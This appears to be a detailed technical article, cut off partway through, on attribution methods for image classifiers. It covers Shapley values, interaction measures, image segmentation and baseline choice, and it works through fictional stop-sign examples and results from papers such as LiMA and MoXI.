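# Attribution methods that credit the joint contributions of image regions to a model's decision

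## Why some image regions matter only in combination

Attribution, in machine learning, means working out which parts of an input a model's output depends on. For an image classifier, the result is usually a heat map laid over the picture, with the warmest colours on the parts that mattered most. Such a map can show, for instance, that a model recognises cows partly by the grass they stand on. In *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) call an attribution faithful when the importance assigned to each region matches that region's actual influence on the output. Revealing the top-ranked regions should then quickly restore the model's response, and removing them should quickly destroy it.

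A heat map assumes that each place in an image can be given a single number. This is a strong assumption, because a classifier may barely respond to either half of a road sign but respond strongly to the whole sign, and it is then not obvious what number each half should get. Chen and colleagues describe regions like these, which have little effect alone but are indispensable as part of a group. The best-known attribution methods still score regions one by one, partly for historical reasons.

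### How each region came to have its own score

The simplest attribution method is to cover part of an image and measure how the model's score changes. In early work on visualising neural networks, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus blocked out patches of an image and ran the classifier again. The score for an object typically fell when they covered that object. This method credits each patch with the drop in score caused by covering it alone.

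Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs no access to the model's internals. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels. LIME makes many copies of the image with random superpixels greyed out, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each superpixel's coefficient is its score. Linearity keeps the explanation readable, but the three warned that if the model is highly non-linear even near the image, there may be no faithful linear explanation. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) keeps LIME's sequence of segmentation, perturbation and regression, and compares ways of segmenting document images.

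Grad-CAM works from the inside. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the picture some pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the class score with respect to each map A_k, average it over all positions to get a weight α_k, and add up the weighted maps:

heat map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

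ReLU sets negative values to zero. On the VGG network the result is a 14 × 14 grid, which software then stretches over the image. The method needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, far less computation than covering patches one at a time. Selvaraju and colleagues call the weights a "partial linearization" of the rest of the network, meaning they describe how the score responds to small changes around the full image, and the method never runs the model on an image with anything missing.

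The assumption that all this rests on became explicit a year later. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction with the same kind of formula:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ_i φ_i z_i

Here z_i is 1 if region i is present and 0 if it is absent, so region i contributes the fixed amount φ_i whatever else is in the picture. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one choice of the amounts meets three conditions: the amounts add up to the model's output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's amount does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. These amounts are the Shapley values of cooperative game theory, and the resulting method is SHAP.

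*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) multiplies the image by many random masks and scores each pixel by the model's average response over the masks that leave that pixel visible. It uses neither superpixels nor regression.

LIME, SHAP and RISE all run the model on combinations of regions, but they then average the results or fit a linear model to them. This gives one number per region and loses the information about which regions depended on each other. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on finding sets of interacting features, still describes many gradient and perturbation methods as capturing the marginal effects of individual features while ignoring interactions.

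### A stop sign in three pieces

To see what goes missing it helps to have an example small enough to compute by hand, and some notation.

A region is one unit of the divided image (a patch, a superpixel or a segment) that is shown or hidden as a whole. N is the set of all n regions in the image. A group S, known in game theory as a coalition, is any subset of N. The group value v(S) is the model's response for the chosen target when only the regions in S are visible and a baseline, such as black or a mean colour, fills the rest.

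Suppose an image has three regions. A and B are the left and right halves of a stop sign, C is the pole, and v is the model's score for "stop sign":

| Visible regions | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

The sign and its scores are fictional, and the results computed from them are the author's own arithmetic.

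The marginal gain of a region i is the change in the score when i joins a given group S:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

How much a region raises the model's score depends on which other regions are already visible. For example, in an image of a sign and a pole, showing either half of the sign (A or B) alone raises the score by 0.05, while showing the pole (C) alone raises it by 0.30. An analyst who tested the regions one at a time would keep the pole and discard both halves of the sign. But when B is already visible, adding A raises the score by 0.75, from 0.05 to 0.80.

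The leave-out effect starts from the other end. It is the response lost when a group S disappears from the full image:

v(N) − v(N without S)

Removing A lowers the score by 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, as does removing B, while removing C lowers it by only 0.10. This reverses the ranking, and here the leave-out ranking is the more sensible one. But the leave-out effects of A and B overlap. Removing both lowers the score by 0.60, hardly more than removing either alone, because losing one half already ruins the sign. Adding their separate effects counts the same loss twice and gives 1.10, more than the whole image's score of 0.90.

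The Shapley value avoids the double counting by averaging over contexts. Reveal the regions one after another, note what each adds at the moment it appears, and average over all possible orders. As a formula, with the sum running over all groups S that do not contain i:

φ(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Three regions can be added in six orders. Region A adds 0.05 in each of the orders ABC, ACB and CAB, 0.75 in BAC, and 0.55 in each of BCA and CBA. These contributions total 2.00, so A's average over the six orders is 0.333. B's average is also 0.333, by symmetry, and C's is 0.233, so the three averages sum to 0.90.

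The other averaging methods give similar results, assuming that RISE's masks hide each region with probability one half and that LIME fits a plain linear model with equal weight on all eight versions of the image. In practice, LIME gives more weight to versions close to the original.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown alone | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Leave-out effect | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
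| Shapley value | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.233 |
| RISE-style average | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Linear fit | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

All three averages correctly rank the halves of the sign above the pole, but none of them identifies A and B as a pair. Adding Shapley values would predict a score of 0.567 for half the sign and the pole together, but the actual score is 0.35. The linear fit is the best additive formula by least squares, yet it predicts 0.225 for A alone (actually 0.05) and 0.575 for A and B together (actually 0.80).

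### Putting a number on the combination

What the additive scores leave out is the interaction, the part of a group's effect that its members, taken separately, do not explain. For two regions i and j in the presence of a context S it is

Δ(i, j | S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

*Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2022) applies this quantity to pairs of pixels. A value near zero means the two pixels contribute almost independently. A positive value means their interaction raises the score, and a negative value means it lowers the score. Averaging over contexts, first within each size of S and then across sizes, gives one number per pair.

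The interaction between the two halves of the sign is 0.70 when nothing else is visible and 0.50 when the pole is visible, an average of 0.60. The interaction between one half and the pole is 0 when nothing else is visible, so the two appear independent, but it is −0.20 when the other half is also visible. The average of −0.10 doesn't describe either case well.

The trouble with pairs is that a pair's interaction shifts as other regions come and go, which means that some of it belongs to larger groups. The Harsanyi dividend sorts this out. It is the effect that appears only when all members of a group are present, after subtracting the effects of every smaller group inside it:

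w(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} v(T)

*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes a group's dividend as the additional benefit of combining its members, beyond what they contribute individually or in smaller patterns. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) interpret each dividend as a logical AND in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*. In their example, the words "take", "it" and "easy" in the sentence "sit down and take it easy" together mean "calm down", and masking any one of the three removes that effect from the output.

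In the stop-sign image the single regions have dividends equal to their solo scores, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30. The dividend of AB is 0.80 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.70. Those of AC and BC are 0. For all three together,

w(ABC) = 0.90 − 0.80 − 0.35 − 0.35 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.30 = −0.20

The seven dividends add up to 0.90, the value of the full image. Ren and colleagues prove the general version: the value of any group is the sum of the dividends of all the groups inside it, the empty one included, so the dividends reproduce the model's output on every one of the 2ⁿ masked versions of the image. No list of n scores can do that in general. They also restate an older result that explains where the Shapley value comes from, namely that it splits each dividend equally among the members of its group:

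φ(i) = Σ_{S containing i} w(S) / |S|

For A this is 0.05 + 0.70/2 − 0.20/3 = 0.333, as before. Most of A's Shapley value therefore comes from its half of the 0.70 that A and B contribute jointly.

If v is a probability, at least half of the −0.20, the apparent overlap between the sign and its pole, comes from the upper limit of the scale. Without the −0.20, the full image would score 1.10, but a probability cannot exceed 1. This is one reason to compute v as log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper limit. Ren and colleagues and Sumiyasu and colleagues use log-odds. Whether two regions interact, and even in which direction, can depend on that choice.

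### Two signs in one picture

The halves of the sign show synergy because together they contribute 0.80, while their separate contributions add up to 0.10. In the opposite case, redundancy, regions carry overlapping evidence and together contribute less than the sum of their separate contributions.

Another fictional image has two identical stop signs, D and E. Either sign is enough for the model's decision, so v(D) = v(E) = v(DE) = 0.8, and an image with neither sign scores 0. Removing just one sign doesn't change the score because the other is still there, so both leave-out effects are 0. Removing both lowers the score by 0.8, so the model does use the signs, but the leave-out effects don't show this. The dividend of the pair is 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.8.

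Showing a region alone misses synergy, and leaving it out misses redundancy, because each test measures the region in only one extreme context, the empty image or the full one. D and E look important when shown alone but not when left out, and the reverse is true of A and B.

The Shapley value averages over both extremes and everything in between, but it doesn't show whether the model needs both regions or only one of them. It gives D and E 0.4 each, where either one is enough for the model. If the 0.8 came instead from a single sign cut in half, with each half worth exactly 0 by itself, the model would need both halves, but the Shapley values would again be 0.4 each.

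In trained models too, at least on tabular data, a feature's attribution score can leave its role unclear. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) examines random forests trained on insurance, wine, housing and bicycle-hire data, and sorts the features in each prediction by how they act. Some are redundant, meaning other features can substitute for them, and some are gated, meaning their effect depends on other features. Predicting which of these two labels a feature carried from its SHAP value alone was close to guesswork, with an accuracy of 0.59. Splitting the value into a main effect and pairwise interactions raised accuracy only to 0.66, while using the summed attribution of all the remaining features raised it to 0.96. The label could therefore be recovered from Shapley quantities, but not from the feature's own score. How far these figures carry over to image regions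 is an open question, though the stop signs show that the ambiguity does not depend on the type of data.

A negative interaction can mean that two regions are redundant or that one suppresses the other, so the common practice of reading positive values as synergy and negative values as redundancy can mislead, although it works for AB and DE. For this reason, *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) scores redundancy separately as substitutability, which requires that either feature alone nearly suffices and that having both changes little. D and E pass that test, but half a sign and the pole do not, even though their average interaction is negative. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) offers a proof, on a small system whose label is the parity of three binary inputs, that no single number can jointly encode a feature's unique, redundant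 and synergistic contributions.

### A duck and the sea

For real images, rankings of regions are usually compared using two curves that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed along with RISE. The insertion curve plots the model's response as regions are added in ranked order to a blank or blurred image, and the deletion curve plots it as regions are removed in ranked order from the full image. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes each curve, with higher being better for insertion and lower for deletion. For the stop sign, with the points joined by straight lines, the order A, B, C has an insertion AUC of 0.433 and a deletion AUC of 0.367, while the order C, A, B, which starts with the best single region, has an insertion AUC of 0.367 and a deletion AUC of 0.433 (author's arithmetic). The curves have known weaknesses, including their dependence on what fills the hidden area.

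Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, compare four ways of ranking image patches on a photograph of a duck on the sea. The model is a small Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. Starting from an empty image, they add patches in order of importance until the model classifies the picture correctly. Three of the methods rank patches by individual score: Grad-CAM, Shapley values, and attention rollout, which derives importance from the network's attention weights. All three select only patches of duck. The fourth, their own method MoXI, picks each patch for what it adds to the patches already visible. It selects patches of both duck and sea, needs the fewest patches, and reaches the highest confidence.

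When MoXI starts from the full photograph and removes regions, it removes only the duck. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a small group of regions that is enough for recognition need not be the same as a small group whose loss prevents it. In the example with two stop signs, D alone is enough for recognition, but the model fails only when both D and E are removed.

Sumiyasu and colleagues say that the duck and the background act in synergy. The picture is good evidence that the patches with the highest individual scores do not make the best group, but it is weaker evidence for synergy. A patch of sea may be chosen next because it gains from the presence of the duck, as A gains from B. Or it may contribute a modest amount of its own while another patch of duck contributes almost nothing, because the visible patches already carry the same evidence. They also argue for this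 second explanation, saying that individual rankings go wrong because they ignore overlapping information. Separating the two explanations would require the group values of the duck patches alone, the sea patches alone, and both together.

In the same paper, Sumiyasu and colleagues demonstrate the overlap more cleanly with a network trained on images of four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The correct answer is the sum of the different digits present, so a repeated digit counts once. With 9, 9, 3 and 1, the answer is 13. In an idealised version of the task, where v is the sum of the different digits visible, the two nines have Shapley values of 4.5 each, ahead of the 3 and the 1 (author's arithmetic). Revealing the digits in order of Shapley value therefore shows both nines first, which gives a sum of 9, whereas a nine and the 3 would give 12. In the experiment, the researchers included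 the largest digit twice in every test image to favour methods that account for interactions. MoXI was more accurate than the Shapley ranking both with two digits visible and with three.

The duck example does not show that backgrounds and objects generally contribute jointly to a model's decision. In the misclassification paper, Sumiyasu and colleagues mark pairs of pixels in a photograph of a shark according to their interaction. The strongly positive pairs cluster around the shark's body, and the pairs with almost no interaction lie mostly over the sea. However, a weak interaction between two sea pixels does not show how either would interact with a pixel on the shark.

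## Dividing the image and hiding parts of it

The stop-sign example gave three regions and a table of scores, but with a real photograph, someone first has to divide the image into regions and decide what the model receives in place of a missing region. Both decisions change the scores, sometimes by more than the choice of attribution method does. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) tested every combination of several segmentations, sampling schemes, ways of hiding regions and attribution methods on three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It concluded that segmentation and smoothing mattered more than the choice of perturbation method.

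### Squares, superpixels and segments

The simplest division is a grid of squares, which does not depend on what is in the picture. MoXI uses a 14 × 14 grid of squares 16 pixels wide, because a standard Vision Transformer already cuts the image into these patches.

Superpixels follow edges of colour. The most common algorithm is SLIC, which *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes as k-means clustering in five dimensions, three for a pixel's colour and two for its position. SLIC spreads k centres evenly over the image, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats until the centres settle. "Nearest" combines both kinds of distance:

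D² = d_colour² + m² (d_position / s)²

Here s is the initial spacing of the centres and m is a weight. A large m gives compact, nearly square regions, and a small m gives irregular ones that closely follow edges. The SLICO variant sets m separately for each superpixel, so the user chooses only the number of regions.

Segment Anything (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, is a neural network that outlines objects. To divide a whole image, software prompts SAM with a grid of points. For each point, SAM produces masks at several scales, such as one for a wheel and one for the whole car. A filter discards low-quality masks and near-duplicates. The user can't set the number of masks in advance.

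SAM's masks also overlap, so a pixel that belongs to two regions could be shown and hidden at once. Chen and colleagues' method, LiMA, therefore compares the masks in pairs and removes any shared pixels from the larger mask. If a wheel's mask lies inside a car's, for example, the wheel's pixels are removed from the car's mask. LiMA then drops masks below a size threshold and groups all pixels that no mask covers into one leftover region. The published pseudocode doesn't add the pixels of dropped masks to the leftover region, so the group N can cover slightly less than the full photograph. Adding those pixels to the leftover region would fix this.

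### How many regions

The number of regions, n, determines how detailed the explanation is and how much computation it needs. The regions can form 2ⁿ groups, about 560 trillion for 49 regions, so every practical method samples the groups or searches among them. Even a simple greedy search, which ranks the regions one at a time, scores n(n + 1)/2 groups, which is 1,225 for 49 regions and 5,050 for 100.

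Chen and colleagues varied the number of SLICO regions while explaining ImageBind, a model that relates images to text, sound and other data. On ImageNet photographs that the model classified correctly, they found:

| Regions | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.7463 | 0.1280 | 20 |
| 64 | 0.7506 | 0.1230 | 39 |
| 77 | 0.7532 | 0.1216 | 59 |
| 100 | 0.7492 | 0.1199 | 158 |

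Doubling the number of regions takes about eight times as long and improves the results very little here. The gain is larger for misclassified photographs, where insertion AUC for the correct class rises from 0.4681 with 49 regions to 0.5285 with 121. A finer division can also make a score worse. For sound, where the regions are squares of a spectrogram, going from an 8 × 8 to a 10 × 10 grid improved deletion on ImageBind but lowered insertion from 0.4164 to 0.3899, and took more than twice as many model runs.

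### SLICO against SAM

Regions shaped like objects seem likely to give better explanations than patches of similar colour. *Re-purposing SAM into Efficient Visual Projectors for MLLM-Based Referring Image Segmentation* (2025) finds SAM's regions better for a different task, picking out the object that a phrase refers to. According to the paper, SLIC superpixels often merge foreground with background and cut large objects into pieces.

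The results for attribution are less consistent. Chen and colleagues ran LiMA with both ways of dividing the image on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet images per model. CLIP ViT-L is a large Vision Transformer that OpenAI trained to match images with text, and LanguageBind is another multimodal model.

| Model | Insertion, SLICO | Insertion, SAM | Deletion, SLICO | Deletion, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
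| CLIP ViT-L | 0.7441 | 0.7151 | 0.0926 | 0.1905 |
| ImageBind | 0.7463 | 0.7341 | 0.1280 | 0.2210 |
| LanguageBind | 0.6058 | 0.6690 | 0.0642 | 0.2228 |

SLICO gives the best results in every comparison except insertion for LanguageBind. Chen and colleagues attribute SAM's weaker results mainly to overly large segments, which lack detail and may include areas that work against the prediction. When a segment includes such areas, ranking the segments cannot separate them from the helpful areas.

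Size can't be the full explanation, though. SAM produces the same masks for a photograph whichever model is being studied, so LanguageBind's better insertion score must come from how that model uses the segments or from differences in which images each model classified correctly. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of region shape, because SLICO always produced 49 regions while SAM's number varied. A fairer test would match the number and size of the regions.

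Six photographs show both outcomes. For a ruddy turnstone, an Australian kelpie and a marmot, the group that LiMA selected covered an average of 21.6% of the image with SLICO and 66.5% with SAM. For a toaster, a green mamba and a mobile phone, the averages were 61.3% with SLICO and 18.1% with SAM, because SLICO had scattered the evidence over many cells. Chen and colleagues picked these images to illustrate the two failures, so we can't tell from them how common each failure is. They recommend capping the size of SAM's masks, subdividing the oversized ones with SLICO, or using held-out images to choose a mixture of the two methods.

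SAM does better when it only guides the grouping. *H-Sets* builds sets of interacting pixels and uses segments to make pixels from the same area more likely to be grouped, so an oversized segment doesn't have to stay whole. For a ResNet on ImageNet, the faithfulness score of *H-Sets* was 0.26 with SAM, 0.21 with Quickshift superpixels and 0.18 with no segmentation. On VGG, DenseNet and MobileNet, the three options were within 0.01 of each other.

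Neither SLICO nor SAM takes the classifier into account. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) warns that ready-made superpixels may miss the content that the prediction relies on, and clusters the classifier's own feature activations instead. In one of its examples, with classifiers trained on STL-10 photographs, a person in the picture gets no superpixel. This approach requires access to the network's internals, and the regions differ between classifiers, which makes their explanations harder to compare.

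### Explain Any Concept

Explain Any Concept, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates a Shapley value for each segment that SAM produces. According to Chen and colleagues, it samples groups of segments and fits a linear surrogate that stands in for the classifier, much as LIME's linear model does, and takes very little computation to run.

The surrogate saves time, but the resulting explanation describes the model only indirectly. *LCE* (2024), a method for ultrasound images, also computes Shapley values over segments but queries the classifier directly, on the grounds that a surrogate makes the explanation less faithful. Linear surrogates are also a problem for measuring joint contributions, because on the scale where a surrogate is linear in the segments, every interaction between them is zero by construction.

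In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, Explain Any Concept scored 0.4349 on insertion and 0.3792 on deletion for CLIP ViT-L, far behind LiMA with SAM (0.7151 and 0.1905). Both methods start from SAM's masks, so SAM is unlikely to explain the gap. The cause might be Explain Any Concept's surrogate, or that it ranks masks by Shapley value instead of searching for the best group. On LanguageBind, Explain Any Concept had the better deletion score, 0.1563 against 0.2228. Chen and colleagues also developed LiMA, so they are reporting results for a competing method.

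### When a boundary cuts through the evidence

In the stop-sign example, A and B appear to have strong synergy, with a dividend of 0.70, only because the division split the sign down the middle. If SAM had outlined the sign as one region, M, then v(M) would be 0.80 and there would be no separate halves to interact.

The dividend of a merged region is the sum of the dividends it absorbs, here 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.70 = 0.80, so the 0.70 of synergy between A and B is now part of M's solo score. Redrawing one object also changes the credit that another receives. The Shapley value of M is 0.70, compared with 0.667 for A and B together before the merge, and the pole's value falls from 0.233 to 0.20 even though its own region did not change (author's arithmetic).

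I would still call the original synergy real, because the model does need both halves, but it is much less interesting than it appears. A model that needs the whole sign and a model that combines the duck with the sea can produce the same positive number, but only the second combines two different pieces of evidence.

Fragmented evidence also makes searching harder. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the gap between a fast search and a full greedy one to images where a fine division breaks up the evidence. Coarser regions keep the fragments together but also merge object parts with background and redundant material. Hierarchical trees of regions, covered in a later section, can keep several scales at once.

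### What to put in the gap

A network that expects a full grid of pixels has to receive something where a region is hidden. Gu and colleagues write the masked image as

x_S = m(S) ⊙ x + (1 − m(S)) ⊙ x₀

where x is the original image, x₀ is the baseline image, m(S) is 1 on the visible pixels and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Every group value except v(N) therefore depends on x₀.

Hidden regions are usually filled with black or a mean colour, both of which add something that was not in the photograph. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) points out that a network can process such fills as uniform black or grey dots, unlike anything in its training data. Blurring avoids hard shapes but removes only fine detail, so a blurred stop sign is still visible as a red blob.

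Inpainting fills the hidden region with plausible content, usually from a generative model. The result looks natural, but if half of a stop sign is hidden, a good inpainting model may use the visible half to restore it.

Vision Transformers can hide patches without filling them with a colour. The network turns each patch into a token, and in every attention layer the tokens exchange information according to weights. The layer computes these weights from scores for pairs of tokens. Attention masking adds a large negative number to the scores for a hidden token, so its weights become practically zero and the other tokens receive nothing from it. Sumiyasu and colleagues recommend this over fill colours, which can introduce new features and so alter Shapley values and interactions. They got better results when they started masking at earlier layers, probably because by later layers the visible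 tokens have already absorbed information from the hidden patch. In their main experiments, they instead drop the hidden patches right after the embedding layer.

Using attention masking as the baseline limits how the image can be divided, because it hides whole tokens. It can't exactly hide a SLICO superpixel or a SAM segment whose edge runs through a patch. It also can't be used with convolutional networks.

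### When the baseline is evidence

On ultrasound images, a benign tumour looks much like the black blocks used for masking. *LCE* reports a classifier that gave an entirely black image a 96% probability of being benign. Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(∅), where v(N) is the response to the full image and v(∅) is the response to the fully hidden image. If the full scan scores 0.99 for benign, the values for all its regions add up to only 0.03 (author's arithmetic), so the tumour could receive almost no credit even if it was decisive.

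The choice of baseline can also shift credit between regions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along the path from baseline to input, gives each feature ½ with the baseline (0, 0), but gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1 with the baseline (1, 0). Both results are correct. In the second case, x₁ already has its input value in the baseline, so only x₂ changes along the path and it gets all the credit.

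The same function shows how a sign can flip. With baseline values b₁ and b₂, the interaction between the two features works out as

f(1, 1) − f(1, b₂) − f(b₁, 1) + f(b₁, b₂) = (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)

This is 1 for the baseline (0, 0), 0 for (1, 0) and −1 for (2, 0) (author's arithmetic). The sign changes when the baseline's value for a feature is higher than the input's.

For the two halves of the stop sign, with the pole hidden throughout, it might look like this. All the scores are made up. Those for black come from the earlier example, and the author calculated the interactions from the scores.

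| Fill | none | A | B | AB | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | +0.70 |
| The sign's own red | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Inpainting that redraws the missing half | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.80 |

The red row could arise from filling the hidden parts with the mean colour of a photograph dominated by the sign. In the inpainting row, the halves are as redundant as the two complete signs D and E were. That result is correct if the question is whether the rest of the image is enough to *infer* the missing half. The black row is closer to a test of whether the model needs to see both halves.

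### Recent experiments on baselines

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) treats a baseline as a neutral input, meaning one on the classifier's decision boundary. The black ultrasound image is clearly not on that boundary. One study the paper reviews found all-zero baselines unreliable and mean images better. Another compared several baselines and found none of them optimal.

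*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested twelve baselines on image classifiers. On one network, four constant fills (zeros, ones, a random colour and the channel mean) gave nearly identical deletion scores, from 0.5368 to 0.5374, while blur scored worse, at 0.5638. Switching from the channel mean to blur also reduced the overlap between the highlighted area and the object from 0.1228 to 0.0973. On a second network, the same switch made little difference to the overlap (0.1556 against 0.1539). Because the effects depended on the network, a baseline that works for one classifier may not work for another. However, the experiment tested baselines for gradients along a path, not for hiding regions.

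The closest evidence for interactions comes from chemistry. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) fits a compact surrogate to a model that classifies molecules, and checks it against exact values computed from every possible group of atoms. The test used 30 molecules of at most 20 atoms for each of three baselines (the mean, zeros and ones). The surrogate recovered Shapley values well under all three, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.976. For pairwise interactions, the similarity was about 0.87 with the mean and with zeros, but only 0.72 with ones, where the model's responses varied far more. This shows that a poor baseline can make interactions harder to estimate even when the Shapley values are still recovered well. It doesn't show whether the exact interactions agree across baselines, because the experiment compared each estimate only with the exact values under the same baseline.

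*OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks that simulate physical processes, compared a zero baseline with the mean of each sample on two problems and found no meaningful difference in faithfulness. It still recommends reporting the baseline with every explanation, because changing the baseline changes the question being asked, and the resulting maps need not correlate. Since two different maps can be equally faithful, a good faithfulness score is a weak argument for choosing a particular baseline.

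### Checks before trusting a group

The quickest check is to run the model on the baseline alone, which takes one run per baseline. If a fully black or blurred image gets a high score for the target class, that baseline is contributing evidence and the analyst should choose another. This check would have revealed the ultrasound problem.

The next step is to use other baselines to recompute any interaction that matters. For one pair of regions, each baseline requires four group values with nothing else visible and another four with the rest of the image visible, so four baselines take at most 32 runs, far fewer than the original search. If the interaction's sign changes between baselines, the finding to report is that the pair's synergy depends on how "absent" is defined.

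The division should be varied too. An analyst can shift the grid by half a patch, ask SLICO for 64 regions instead of 49, or switch to SAM with a cap on mask size. Region numbers don't correspond across divisions, so the analyst should compare the pixels selected at an equal share of the image. When two interacting regions touch, it is worth moving the boundary between them, or merging them and looking at the image again. If the merged region is a single object, the interaction probably reflects where the boundary was drawn.

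It also helps to damage the selected regions in ways other than masking. Sumiyasu and colleagues repeated their deletion test with fog and with random noise instead of hidden patches, and damaging the patches MoXI selected still reduced accuracy fastest. When they used adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes computed to mislead the network, attention rollout did slightly better.

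## Scoring a group by keeping it and by leaving it out

Once the image is divided and a baseline chosen, an analyst can run the model on any group of regions, but finding the best group also requires a score for comparing them. The most obvious score, the group value v(S), ranks the pole above either half of the sign in the stop sign example. The leave-out effect ranks the halves first, but it gives each of two identical signs a score of zero. LiMA, from Chen and colleagues, computes both scores for every group and adds two smaller terms.

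### Consistency and collaboration

Both of LiMA's main terms use the network's features, the list of numbers it computes from an image just before the final classification step. Write F(x_S) for the features when only the group S is visible and the rest of the image is black. LiMA compares these features with a target vector f, which represents the class to be explained. For CLIP and other models that match images with text, f is the text encoder's output for that class. For an ordinary classifier, f comes from the final fully connected layer, which holds one list of weights per class. The two scores are

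consistency(S) = cos(F(x_S), f)

collaboration(S) = 1 − cos(F(x_{N without S}), f)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Consistency is high if the group alone still resembles the target, and collaboration is high if the rest of the image no longer resembles it. Scoring each group therefore takes two runs of the model, one with only the group visible and one with only the group hidden.

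Most of the collaboration score can be a constant. Suppose the full image has a similarity of 0.30 to the target, and hiding a group lowers this to 0.18. Collaboration is then 0.82, but 0.70 of that is the same for every group in the image, and only the remaining 0.12 is the group's leave-out effect. The constant doesn't affect which group scores highest. With v(S) as the cosine similarity, maximising consistency plus collaboration is the same as maximising the two-sided score

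J(S) = v(S) + [v(N) − v(N without S)]

*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on faster search, uses this form and weights both halves equally. It calls the score a "sufficiency–necessity proxy". The selected group should be enough to restore the model's response, and removing it should reduce the response.

The target vector f affects what both terms measure. In the first version of the method, published in 2024, Chen and colleagues explained face recognition models, which compare faces instead of sorting them into classes. They used the features of the full image as f, so consistency measured how much of the network's whole description of the image the group preserved. With that target, a group from a photograph of a stop sign and a dog would have to include some of both to score well, even if the analyst only wanted to know about the sign. Using a text vector or a class's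 own weights as f avoids this problem.

### Confidence and effectiveness

The third term rewards groups for which the model gives a definite answer. If the model assigns probability p_i to each of K classes when it sees only the group, then

confidence(S) = 1 + (Σ_i p_i log p_i) / log K

The confidence term is 1 minus the ratio of the output's entropy to its largest possible value. It is 0 if all classes are equally likely and 1 if the model puts all its probability on one class. The term is meant to steer the search away from masked images unlike anything in the training data. In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues took the uncertainty from a second network trained for that purpose, while the revised version calculates it from the model's own output.

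It does this imperfectly. The formula doesn't include the target class, so a group that makes the model certain of the wrong class gets the maximum score. A model that splits its probability equally between two of 1,000 classes still scores 0.90. A confident prediction also doesn't mean that the image resembles the network's training data. The ultrasound classifier from the previous section gave an all-black image a 96% probability of being benign, which would earn a confidence score of 0.76 if the classifier had two classes (author's arithmetic).

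Effectiveness, the fourth term, discourages groups whose members look alike to the network:

effectiveness(S) = Σ_{i in S} min_{j in S, j ≠ i} dist(F(x_i), F(x_j))

Here F(x_i) is the feature vector of region i shown alone, and dist is cosine distance, one minus the cosine. Each member contributes its distance to the nearest other member, and a region alone in its group contributes 0. The two identical stop signs would have almost the same features, so the second would add almost nothing, as intended. But two halves of one sign may also look alike, and the search should keep those together. Similar features indicate redundancy only if either region can replace the other, and computing this term never involves running the model on the two regions together.

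The full score that LiMA maximises is

20 · consistency + 5 · collaboration + 0.05 · confidence + 0.01 · effectiveness

Chen and colleagues chose these weights from experience, partly because the terms have different scales. The last two terms, confidence and effectiveness, have so little influence that the two main terms decide the result except in near-ties. Raising confidence from 0 to 1 adds 0.05, the same as raising consistency by 0.0025. If all 49 regions were at distance 1 from their nearest neighbours, effectiveness would add 0.49, the same as raising consistency by about 0.025 (author's arithmetic).

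### What the two sides count

Harsanyi dividends make it possible to see exactly what goes into each side. Since a group's value is the sum of the dividends inside it, v(N) adds up every dividend in the image, and v(N without S) adds up those that involve no member of S. Subtracting one from the other leaves the dividends of every group that shares at least one region with S:

v(S) = Σ w(T), over all groups T inside S

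v(N) − v(N without S) = Σ w(T), over all groups T that touch S

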